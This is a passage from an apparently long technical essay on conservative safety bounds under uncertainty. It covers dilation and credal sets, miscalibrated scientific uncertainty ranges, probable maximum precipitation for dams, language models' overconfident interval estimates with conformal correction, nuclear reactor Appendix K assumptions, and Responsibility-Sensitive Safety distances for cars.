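If the coins don't match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1 − *b*. Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, either report widens this probability from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. They imagined a patient with a 1/2 chance of a fatal disease and a blood test that would have the same effect on that chance, and asked whether the patient should pay to avoid the test.

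The same thing could happen with the vessel. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its cooling pump has failed. A lamp should light when the pump fails, but an electrician may have wired it backwards, and nobody knows how likely that is. A lit lamp means that the pump has failed if the wiring is right, but that it is working if the wiring is wrong. A dark lamp means the reverse. Whether the lamp is lit or dark, the probability of failure ranges from 0 to 1 once the operator has seen it. An operator who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of failure could leave the vessel alone before looking at the lamp but not afterwards.

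Defenders of credal sets reply that the lamp is relevant unless the wiring has exactly a 1/2 chance of being right, and that nobody has grounds for that figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the credal set to a group of people who agree about the pump but disagree about the wiring. Once they see the lamp, they reasonably disagree about the pump too.

The philosopher Roger White objected that people who know they will end up with the range from 0 to 1 should adopt it immediately. The reply is that a lit lamp and a dark lamp lead to different sets of distributions, even though the range for the probability that the pump has failed is the same. If the operator then learns that the wiring is right, a lit lamp means that the pump has failed and a dark lamp means that it is working. The interval from 0 to 1 does not record this difference.

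Others blame the method of updating. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) attributes dilation to mis-specified inference rather than to imprecise probability. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores updating rules that can narrow the set. But choosing a rule because it gives narrower results would be risky, since the wide range may correctly reflect how little anyone knows about the lamp.

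A verifier can avoid some of the trouble by judging a whole policy in advance. An operator whose policy is to leave the vessel whatever the lamp shows has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it with a failed pump, under either wiring. A monitor that recalculated after checking the lamp would call the operator back every time. The advance guarantee is sound, but it averages over lit and dark lamps, and if the wiring is correct, the pump has failed every time the lamp is lit.

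The practical remedy is to learn about the lamp. If the wiring has at least a 90 per cent chance of being right, the upper probability of failure falls to about 0.1 per cent when the lamp is dark. When the lamp is lit, the probability of failure is between 8 and 100 per cent, so the operator should stay.

### What stronger assumptions buy

Dilation can also occur with real medical tests. Obradović and Ziegler (2026), in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, prove that a test causes dilation exactly when the evidence about its accuracy is consistent both with the test being useless and with it being informative. For such a test, a doctor who uses maximin never does better by updating on the result than by ignoring it, and does worse after at least one of the two results.

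They applied this to an influential 2020 study that compared chest scans for COVID-19 with a laboratory test, which can itself miss infections. Scans were positive for 96.5 per cent of patients with a positive laboratory test, and the study recommended scans as a primary tool in epidemic areas. The study contributed to some Dutch hospitals adopting them early in the pandemic.

Suppose the laboratory test detects 90 per cent of infections and never gives a false positive. The scan's accuracy then depends on how its errors relate to those of the laboratory test. For a patient with a 50 per cent probability of infection before the scan, the study's figures and Obradović and Ziegler's formulas give the following results.

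| Assumption about the two tests' errors | After a positive scan | After a negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, given whether the patient is infected | 58% | 11% |
| Any relationship consistent with the data | 49% to 58% | 9% to 54% |

A negative scan is strong evidence against infection if we assume independence, but several researchers consider that assumption implausible for tests like these. Without it, both ranges include the original 50 per cent, so the scan causes dilation. Obradović and Ziegler also allowed for sampling error and could not reject the hypothesis that the scan causes dilation.

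The economist Charles Manski calls the general trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He has long urged researchers to show what follows from weak assumptions before adding stronger ones. The two rows of the table do this for the scan, and the earlier table did it for the safeguards, so a reader can see how much of a bound comes from the data and how much from assuming independence.

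### When evidence cannot narrow the range

A wholly vacuous prior can prevent learning altogether. Suppose the operator considers only two of the earlier theories about the vessel's valve: good, with a 1 per cent chance of sticking each night, or faulty, with a 40 per cent chance. Let *h* be the prior probability that it is faulty. After *n* nights without a problem, the posterior is

0.6ⁿ*h* ÷ (0.6ⁿ*h* + 0.99ⁿ(1 − *h*)).

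The posterior is 0 if *h* is 0 and 1 if *h* is 1. A credal set that contains every *h* from 0 to 1 therefore still gives every posterior from 0 to 1 after any number of quiet nights. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Walley accepted the result and saw little wrong with it, because a wholly vacuous prior represents complete ignorance. He added that a nearly vacuous prior can still lead to reasonable conclusions. For example, if *h* is between 0.01 and 0.99, the upper probability that the valve is faulty falls to 40 per cent after ten quiet nights and to 0.4 per cent after twenty. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a wholly vacuous prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

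Another proposal is to discard distributions that made the observed data extremely unlikely. This would remove priors that put the probability of a faulty valve close to 1. It resembles the plausibility cut-off in Bengio's guardrail, and someone has to choose the threshold. Infra-Bayesian learners instead compare separate hypotheses and rule out those that the observations contradict.

### The precise edges of an imprecise set

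In the valve example, the modeller avoided a precise prior but still had to choose exact bounds, 0.01 and 0.99. Critics ask why anyone who finds a single probability too precise should accept a set with exact bounds. A set of sets would raise the same question. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues for stopping at a single precise probability.

Putting a probability on each member of the set and averaging doesn't help, because the result is a single probability again. As with the worn valve, that average can understate the risk. Lyon (2017) instead interprets imprecise probabilities as a model of vague belief, combined with a best guess. On this view, the set's edges need not match a sharp boundary in anyone's beliefs.

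The Stanford Encyclopedia's practical answer is that a model needs only enough detail for its purpose. A model of a cannonball's path can leave out the moon's gravity, which a model of the tides has to include. Walley adds that a credal set need not describe a person's beliefs completely. An engineer who is sure only that a failure probability is below 1 per cent can state 1 per cent as an upper bound without claiming that it is the exact limit of what is plausible.

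An engineer who is unsure of an upper limit can raise it to be safe. A single probability has no comparable safe direction, because raising the probability that a valve is faulty lowers the probability that it is good, and another decision may depend on that. But raising an upper limit can rule out actions that the lower limit would have allowed. If the modeller raises the upper limit on the prior probability of a fault from 0.99 to 0.999, the upper probability of a fault after twenty quiet nights rises from 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. An operator who may leave only if that probability is below 1 per cent could leave under the first prior but not the second.

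Five more quiet nights would bring the wider prior's upper probability below 0.4 per cent. An operator needs to decide between 0.99 and 0.999 if they must act on the twentieth night, but not if they can wait those five nights.

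## How often stated bounds contain the truth

To decide how far to raise an upper limit for safety, an engineer needs to know how wrong such limits usually are. Past estimates provide evidence. Physicists have long published ranges for the quantities they measure, and later measurements show which ranges were right. Dam engineers have tried to estimate the most rain that could ever fall on a river basin. More recently, researchers have asked language models for ranges and counted how many missed the true answer.

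These records show how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge. They don't directly measure how often safety bounds fail, because most of the ranges are probabilistic, and even well-calibrated 98 per cent ranges miss the truth 2 per cent of the time.

### Physical constants

Physicists usually report a measurement as a value plus or minus a standard uncertainty. If their errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, the true value would lie within one standard uncertainty of the reported value about 68 per cent of the time and within two about 95 per cent of the time.

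*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives two examples of larger errors. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Before 1973, six measurements of the violation of a symmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements then differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody had found the cause.

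According to the blog Overcoming Bias, which summarises the paper's results, the true value fell outside the 98 per cent range for 7 per cent of 306 estimates of particle properties, compared with the expected 2 per cent. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share of misses ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same pattern in several kinds of nuclear and particle measurement. The pattern persisted as physicists gained experience. Successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives came closer to the modern value, but physicists also reported smaller uncertainties, so the errors stayed just as large relative to the stated ranges.

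### Forty thousand measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured at least five times. Instead of comparing each measurement with a known truth, Bailey compared measurements of the same quantity in pairs. For two results *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, the size of the disagreement is

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| ÷ √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

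If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a normal distribution, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5 per cent of pairs and almost never exceed 5. The table gives the observed rates. In the interlaboratory comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated food sample, without knowing one another's results.

| Field | Measurements | Pairs with *z* above 2 | Pairs with *z* above 5 | Value of *z* that 5% of pairs exceed |
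|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,580 | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 8,469 | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 14,097 | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Expected from the bell curve | | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |

Moderate disagreements were about three to eight times as common as expected, and very large ones were at least tens of thousands of times as common. Scientists judged the typical size of their errors fairly well but greatly underestimated how often extreme errors occur, which is discouraging for bounding because bounds depend on the extremes.

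Bailey rules out several simple explanations. If scientists had understated every uncertainty by the same factor, the bell curve would be wider, but disagreements would still quickly become rarer as they got larger. Selective publication could not explain the results either, because journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false result five standard uncertainties from the truth. Old work was not the cause, since the interlaboratory data were the newest and had the most outliers.

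Bailey favours an explanation that combines mistakes with causes that nobody thought of. For the first five years of the LEP particle collider, for example, physicists did not know that current leaking from nearby electric railway lines was disturbing its magnets. Scientists look for such effects by repeating a measurement under different conditions, and they are more likely to notice large ones. But they can make only a few truly independent checks. Bailey shows that a few checks would leave about the observed pattern of errors if the sizes of hidden errors follow a power law, in which errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. The sizes of power cuts, industrial accidents and oil spills follow similar laws.

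Great care can make outliers rarer. Six leading national laboratories, which share methods and regularly compare results, had far fewer outliers than usual when they measured physical standards such as mass and length. They had many more in chemical analysis. Laboratories that share a method can also share its errors, and comparing their results in pairs would not reveal those errors, so Bailey's rates may be too low.

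### How much wider a safety bound would have to be

A safety engineer can state a wider range than a physicist, whose measurement becomes useless if its range is very wide. Bailey's figures give some idea of the width needed. To contain 95 per cent of disagreements, a range in nuclear physics has to be twice as wide as the bell curve implies, and a range for interlaboratory comparisons has to be more than four times as wide.

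Making misses much rarer requires far wider ranges. In nuclear physics, 3.3 per cent of pairs disagreed by more than 5 combined uncertainties and 0.9 per cent by more than 10, so doubling the width cut the misses by a factor of almost four. If each further doubling cut them fourfold, reducing the misses to one in a million would take about 950 combined uncertainties, compared with about 5 if errors followed a bell curve. Nobody has data that far out, so 950 is only an illustration, but it shows why "make the range several times wider" is poor advice for very rare harms.

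Forecasts of social quantities did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter examined the low and high projections that the United Nations made in 1972 for national populations in 1985, and US government projections of energy production and use in 1990. Forecasters usually present such pairs as a range that should contain most possible outcomes, so the pairs resemble a world model's bounds more closely than a physicist's uncertainty does. In 47 of the 182 energy sectors with a range in the 1983 projections, the true figure was more than 100 times as far from the central forecast as the edge of the range was. The projections made in 1985 and 1987 had about the same share of such misses, although 1990 was much closer.

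Shlyakhter proposes multiplying stated ranges by a safety factor based on past errors in the same field. Shlyakhter's fitted curves imply that 95 per cent ranges should be about twice as wide for physical constants and four times as wide for population and energy projections. But the fits exclude the most extreme misses, including all 47 of those sectors, so even the fourfold factor is too small for the energy data as a whole.

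Widening the range can help here in a way it could not for the vessel, where no range of heat inputs could allow for someone pouring in hot liquid. A wide enough range for a measured result can contain the truth even if nobody has thought of the railway, because it bounds the final quantity. Modellers who can bound an outcome directly are therefore better protected against missing mechanisms than those who bound its causes.

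None of these studies tests bounds that come from a known physical constraint, such as the circuit breaker on the vessel's heater. The evidence applies mainly to bounds that people estimate from experience, which are often the only kind available for ecosystems, economies and human behaviour.

### The most rain that could fall

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants to withstand the floods that would result from the probable maximum precipitation, or PMP. Despite the word "probable", the US weather agency NOAA has defined PMP as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given place, area, duration and time of year.

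The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review by the bodies that advise the US government on science, describes how analysts estimate this limit:

1. They collect records of the most extreme storms.
2. They decide which of those storms could also have occurred over the river basin in question.
3. They increase each storm's rainfall to allow for the moistest air that could have fed it.
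4. They adjust the result for moisture and terrain at the new location.

The third step starts from a simple model,

*P* = *E* × *q* × *w* × *D*,

where *P* is the depth of rain, *E* is how efficiently the storm turns water vapour into rain, *q* is the moisture in the air, *w* is how fast the air rises and *D* is the storm's duration. Analysts had no measurements of *w* for historical storms. They therefore assume that at least one storm in the records came close to the greatest possible combination of *E* and *w*, and that this combination does not depend on moisture. The estimate is then

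PMP = observed rain × (greatest possible moisture ÷ observed moisture).

Suppose a storm dropped 200 millimetres of rain in an hour from air containing 40 millimetres of water, and the air there could contain 50. The estimated limit is 200 × 50/40 = 250 millimetres. But later research suggests that extreme one-hour rainfall increases by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture, because moister air also strengthens the storm. That would raise the limit to between 275 and 300 millimetres.

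Other steps depend even more on judgment. In July 1942 a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped a record 780 millimetres in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on where analysts think a similar storm could occur. One influential map showed such a storm as possible anywhere in a band about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, but not beyond the crest of the Appalachians. The National Academies called this plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for it.

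Analysts limit the moisture ratio to 1.5 to avoid excessive adjustments, but nobody has clearly justified that number. They may also use a humidity level that occurs about once a century as the "greatest possible" moisture. The supposed upper limit therefore depends on inputs that are not upper limits themselves.

The National Academies state that estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) "can be and have been exceeded". According to *PMP and Climate Variability and Change*, engineers previously used the term "maximum possible precipitation", which gave the impression that a dam designed for it had no risk of failure. They abandoned the term as records of more extreme events accumulated.

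In 2024 the National Academies proposed dropping the idea of a maximum altogether. Under the new definition, PMP would be a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a specified period of climate. The committee gave several reasons:

- Neither physical arguments nor statistics have made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit.
- Climate change alters extreme rainfall, and the old methods do not allow for it.
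- The storm records are too patchy for anyone to calculate how uncertain a PMP estimate is. Surveyors were more likely to investigate storms that killed people or damaged railways, and did less of this work once the era of dam building ended.
- Dam safety agencies increasingly compare risks, which requires probabilities.

Someone then has to choose the probability. By rough assessments, the annual chance of exceeding current PMP estimates is between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, so the committee calculated that a standard of one in 10,000 would expose about two dams a year to catastrophic failure. Rainfall records cover at most a few centuries, so the committee wants to estimate these probabilities by running detailed climate models many times.

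This history supports the critics of bounding. The limits rested on scientific judgment about storms and were sometimes wrong. The proposed remedy is a predictive model, which bounding was meant to avoid.

But the limits were useful. The National Academies call PMP a successful engineering standard because floods beyond the design criteria have rarely caused failures. Engineers also used it for decades when they could not have predicted the probabilities of storms that extreme. An earlier review, in 1994, found flaws in the method but no clearly better alternative. A false bound can still protect people if events rarely exceed it, provided nobody treats the remaining risk as zero. A verifier would treat that risk as zero unless the modeller added an allowance for error.

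### Asking language models for ranges

AI systems that help build world models will have to suggest bounds as well as equations. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *LLMs are Overconfident*, using rough-estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten, which for the pennies is 10¹³. The main tests used three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI.

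The models' 99 per cent confidence ranges contained the answer only about 65 per cent of the time. Asking for more certainty made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for 90 per cent certainty, 59 per cent when they asked for 95 and 64 per cent when they asked for 99.

The researchers also gave each range a score that counts both its width and any miss. For a range from *L* to *U* and a permitted miss rate α, the score is

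(*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth lies outside the range.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives an honest range gets the best score on average. At 99 per cent, α is 0.01, so each power of ten by which a range misses adds as much to the score as 200 powers of ten of extra width. The three models' average scores at this level were between 238 and 322. Every answer in the set was between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so an uninformative range covering that whole span would have scored 200, better than all three models.

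Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own probability distribution. If that part is a random stretch containing 65 per cent of the probability, even a perfect 99 per cent range for it contains only 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64 per cent, of the whole. This would explain why asking for more certainty does so little to make the ranges contain the truth more often. One remedy would be to ask the same question many times and combine the more extreme bounds from the answers.

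Larger and newer models give ranges that contain the truth more often, but still less often than they should. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about numbers that later appeared in the news, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a range meant to contain the answer 90 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the answer 79.1 per cent of the time, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 at 75.3 per cent. DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5 per cent. Most models' ranges contained the answer more than 80 per cent of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65 per cent of the time when it was above 100,000.

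Qin and Andriushchenko also varied the instructions and the amount of reasoning. The first two rows of the table come from tests with article search, and the other rows come from tests where the models received only background information.

| Change | Model | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a 90% range instead of leaving the level open | GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% |
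| Raise reasoning effort from low to high | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.6% |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 72.7% |
| The same | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | 65.0% |
| The same | GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.0% |

Neither change closed the gap. Qin and Andriushchenko suggested training models with a version of the score above as the reward, but did not test this. Newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models generally did better than their predecessors, so later models may have narrowed the gap further.

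The reward would have to match the miss rate that the application can tolerate. With α at 0.1, missing by a given distance is penalized only 20 times as much as widening the interval by that distance, so training would produce a model whose intervals miss one time in ten. For a one-in-a-million safety bound, the multiplier would be 2 million, and training would contain very few examples of the misses that mattered.

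Widening a range doesn't help much if it is in the wrong place. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted the performance of algorithms. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals, but the median model's ranges contained the true value only 13.9 per cent of the time. Ranges chosen at random contained it 36.5 per cent of the time, and only one of the eight models, a version of Claude, did better.

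### Correcting ranges with conformal prediction

Epstein and colleagues adjusted the ranges to contain the truth as often as stated, without changing the models. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how far past ranges missed the true values and widens new ones accordingly. It works even if the original ranges come from a poor model.

Suppose an engineer predicts a range for the vessel's highest temperature each night, and has done so for 99 nights. To turn these predictions into reliable 90 per cent ranges, the engineer would:

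1. Calculate for each past night how far the true temperature lay outside the range. If it was inside, the score is negative and shows how far it was from the nearer edge.
2. Sort the 99 scores and find the 90th smallest, say 1.5 degrees.
3. Widen the next night's range by 1.5 degrees at each end.

If the hundredth night is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. There is therefore a 90 per cent chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case the widened range contains the true temperature. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the engineer uses the score in position

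*k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

Epstein and colleagues fitted the correction on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. Coverage rose to almost exactly the stated levels for all three models. At the 99 per cent level, average scores improved to between 109 and 125, better than the score of the vacuous range. The corrected ranges were still far from tight, since a range that always contained the true value would have to span more than 100 powers of ten to score that badly.

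The method needs a lot of data to guarantee a very low miss rate. If *k* is larger than *n*, no past score is extreme enough, and only an infinitely wide range has the guarantee. A finite 99 per cent range requires at least 99 past cases, and a finite range with a miss rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

The guarantee is also only an average over all cases. Suppose 80 per cent of nights are easy to predict and 20 per cent are hard. If the ranges contain the truth on every easy night and on half of the hard ones, they contain it on 90 per cent of nights overall. An operator who cares most about the hard nights has ranges that are right only half the time on those nights. An AI system that searches for plans could end up choosing mostly actions whose outcomes are hard to predict, where the ranges are also less reliable than the average.

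All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The competition questions met this assumption because both halves came from the same collection. The vessel would not meet it if all 99 nights were mild and the next one was frosty. With conformal prediction, someone still has to judge whether the next case belongs with the earlier ones, but not how wide a range should be.

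The conformal guarantee assumes that calibration cases resemble new ones, and an AI system's own predictions can break this assumption. When a robot predicts future camera images from its previous predictions, small errors accumulate. Mao and colleagues found that the images can become so unlike the training data that safety estimates based on them are unreliable. While the robot runs, their method therefore adjusts the network that judges safety, without anyone labeling new images. This kept the network's accuracy high in tests with simulated and physical vehicles and a simulated balancing task. But the guarantee still requires similar calibration cases, which are hardest to collect when a system is about to do something for the first time.

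## What conservative bounds have cost in engineering practice

Statistical calibration needs past cases, but some kinds of accident have never happened. In the early 1970s American regulators had to decide whether a nuclear reactor would survive a sudden break in its largest cooling pipe, which had never occurred at a commercial plant. They prescribed cautious assumptions, and the research came later. Since then, carmakers have used bounds on how other drivers might behave, and aircraft manufacturers have used bounds that cover everything a flight-control program might do. In each case engineers had to decide how cautious to be, and they could eventually measure what they had given up by being cautious.

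### A broken pipe in a reactor

When a main pipe breaks, the hot water in the reactor flashes to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which sits in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. Emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the cladding becomes brittle enough to shatter.

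Under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.46, a plant's owner must calculate that the cladding would stay at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C) and that oxidation would use up no more than 17 per cent of its thickness. Appendix K to the regulation prescribes how to do the calculation. Its assumptions include the following:

- The reactor was running at 102 per cent of its licensed power when the pipe broke. The extra 2 per cent allows for errors in the instruments, according to NRC (1999), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
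- The fuel gives off 20 per cent more decay heat than a 1971 industry standard predicts, and has been in the reactor for ever.
- While the water is escaping, the cladding never returns to the most efficient kind of boiling, even if conditions would allow it.
- If water rises through the core at less than an inch per second, only steam cools the fuel.

The owner must also assume that one piece of emergency equipment fails, and that it is the one whose loss does most harm.

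Choosing the temperature limit took a public hearing in 1973. Staff slides from the NRC's *Meeting with Stakeholders Regarding Potential Changes to 50.46 Criteria* (2002) reproduce part of the record. Westinghouse wanted a limit of at least 2,700°F, Combustion Engineering and a group of utilities 2,500°F, Babcock and Wilcox 2,400°F, and General Electric 2,300°F. The commissioners chose 2,200°F, lower than any of these proposals. They had seen reassuring stress calculations and tests in which hot cladding survived sudden cooling, but they thought relying on these would assume knowledge of the detailed process in the core "that we do not believe is justified". They preferred to keep the metal ductile, so that it would probably stay intact whatever the details of that process were.

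The commissioners could not predict the accident, so they chose a condition that would be safe across many versions of it, which is close to what advocates of bounding recommend. They still needed measurements of how fast zirconium oxidises and when it turns brittle.

### How much margin the assumptions added

A decade later, researchers had computer models realistic enough to estimate the margin. Rohatgi, Yuelys-Miksis and Saha of Brookhaven National Laboratory, in the NRC's *Twelfth Water Reactor Safety Research Information Meeting* (1985), simulated a complete break in a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops. They ran the simulation first with realistic physics and conditions, then with the same physics but the conditions that licensing required. Westinghouse supplied a full licensing calculation for comparison.

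| Calculation | Hottest cladding |
|---|---|
| Realistic physics and conditions | 527°C |
| Realistic physics, licensing conditions | 799°C |
| The same, with the main pumps' rotors locked | 880°C |
| Licensing physics and conditions | 1,191°C |
| Legal limit | 1,204°C |

The licensing calculation gave a temperature 664 degrees higher than the realistic one, and only 13 degrees below the limit. Cautious conditions, including the locked rotors, accounted for 353 degrees of the difference, and cautious physics for the other 311. A second paper at the meeting, on a General Electric reactor, used realistic physics with licensing-type conditions and found a peak of 582°C. These figures compare one simulation with another, because no one would break a pipe in a working reactor as a test, but the researchers could check parts of the realistic models against experiments.

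Conservative assumptions also changed the course of the accident that engineers studied. In the realistic Westinghouse calculation, the cladding was hottest 2.5 seconds after the break, before emergency cooling could affect it. With licensing conditions and locked rotors, the peak came after 100 seconds, and the peak temperature depended on the emergency system. An engineer who relied on the second calculation could spend years improving equipment that had no effect on the peak in the realistic one.

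Robert Minogue, the NRC's director of research, described a more serious distortion at the same meeting. Early safety work had concentrated on large breaks, in the belief that one extreme case could represent all accidents. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a small leak through a stuck valve, had shown that this was "a questionable assumption". A correct bound on the large break could still leave operators unprepared for a small one.

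### The 1988 change

The NRC's final rule (Federal Register, 1988) let owners replace the prescribed assumptions with a realistic model. An owner who does so must compare the model with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the cladding stays within the limits. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. It also let owners keep using Appendix K indefinitely.

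According to the rule, less conservative calculations could save some plants several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. A plant that could raise its power by 5 per cent would save between $18m and $127m, in present value, on replacement electricity over its remaining life. Less conservative calculations could also improve safety by letting designers arrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons strike the wall of the reactor vessel, which lowers the risk that the wall cracks when cold water hits it.

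One commenter objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that the margins had served the public well in 1974, when great uncertainty remained, but that keeping unnecessary ones used resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It also estimated that large breaks were so unlikely that the choice of method had little effect on public risk. This estimate makes the excess margin look wasteful, and it also means that the rule's critics could not have expected much extra danger from removing it.

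Replacing the bounds took a great deal of knowledge. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) reports the results of a joint research programme by the United States, Germany and Japan. Westinghouse's realistic method for large breaks filled five volumes, which the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory reviewed for the NRC. The NRC expected its staff to spend about one person-year on each new general model, and expected only three or four models because many plants would not benefit.

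Twelve years after the change, NRC staff reported that most evaluations still followed Appendix K. For those plants the loose bound was apparently good enough, or at least cheaper than a better one. Some owners wanted to change only one assumption. They had bought instruments that measured reactor power more accurately, so they no longer needed the whole 2 per cent allowance. The NRC approved a 1 per cent power increase for one of the Comanche Peak reactors in Texas in 1999, and its *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) allowed other plants to reduce the allowance too. Plants could justify the reduction with evidence about a flow meter and needed no new research on boiling water.

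### Cautious assumptions that were wrong

The same research also found mistakes that could make a reactor look safer than it was. Appendix K had listed the Dougall-Rohsenow formula as an acceptable way to calculate how much heat the cladding loses to steam and droplets. Later experiments showed that the formula overstates this heat loss in some conditions, so the calculated cladding temperature is too low.

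The NRC removed the formula from the list in 1988 but let existing models keep it, because comparisons with realistic calculations showed that those models were still very conservative overall. If an owner's changes lowered such a model's calculated peak temperature by 50°F (28°C) or more, the owner would have to stop using the formula where it gave unsafe results. This is a reasonable way to manage a known error, but it relies on other assumptions being conservative enough to offset the error, and a later correction could remove that margin.

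The NRC requires owners to report errors or changes that move the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F in total. They must add the sizes of the shifts without letting rises and falls cancel. Some companies wanted to report only errors in the unsafe direction, but the NRC refused because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model.

By 2002 its staff had found three more processes that Appendix K did not address and that could make the cladding hotter than calculated:

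- Hot metal can boil the water in the channel that feeds the core from outside. The steam bubbles make the column of water lighter, so it pushes water into the core more slowly.
- Steam can sweep emergency water out through the break before it reaches the core.
- Broken fuel pellets can fall into a part of the cladding that has swollen, which concentrates heat there.

The staff proposed replacing the 1971 decay-heat standard with one from 1994, which would lower the assumed heat by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. They recommended that anyone using the new option account for all three processes in their model and show that it was still conservative enough.

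They judged other assumptions by the evidence. Experiments had shown that water droplets travel up with the steam even when the core floods slowly, so the steam-only rule could be dropped. Evidence about boiling while the water escapes was sparse, so that restriction should stay. A newer oxidation formula fitted the data on many alloys but needed an adjustment because it understated the heat released at high pressure.

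Even the 17 per cent oxidation limit was based on unrepresentative tests. Steam flowing past a sample carries away most of the hydrogen that the reaction produces. Steam can stagnate inside a swollen tube, and the metal then absorbs several times as much hydrogen. Researchers discovered around 1980 that such cladding could be brittle at less than 17 per cent oxidation. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* later proposed new limits because research had identified more ways that cladding becomes brittle.

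The prescribed assumptions were still in force in August 2026, according to *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules. The NRC wants safety assessments to focus on "credible, realistic risks", according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule it proposed in response to a presidential order. Under the proposal, owners could change some methods without prior review if they adopted an accepted programme for checking their models and measuring the models' uncertainty. The proposal would also address how broken fuel moves in more highly enriched designs. Half a century after the hearing, regulators are still replacing cautious assumptions with knowledge and finding processes that those assumptions were not designed to cover.

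### How hard the car in front can brake

Bounding other drivers has required much less physics. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They wanted a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than the human rate they quoted. Demonstrating that rate by road testing would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they changed the planning software. A simulator wouldn't solve this, because a new driving policy might confuse human drivers in ways the simulator's designers had never seen.

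RSS bounds what nearby drivers will do instead of predicting it. Its simplest rule sets a minimum distance between two cars going the same way. If the rear car travels at speed *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*f, the distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *v*f²/(2*B*),

or zero if that is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it might accelerate before it responds, *b* is the least it will then brake, and *B* is the most the front car might brake. The first three terms add up to the rear car's longest stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest.

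Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, might speed up by 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 5 m/s² or more. Its longest stopping distance is

15 + 0.25 + 31²/10 = 111.35 metres.

If the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², it needs at least 30²/12 = 75 metres to stop, so the rear car must stay 36 metres behind. If the front car can brake at 9 m/s², it can stop in 50 metres, and the minimum gap grows to 61 metres.

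The table shows how this affects traffic if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap. A car that changes lanes needs a safe gap in front of it and must leave one for the car behind.

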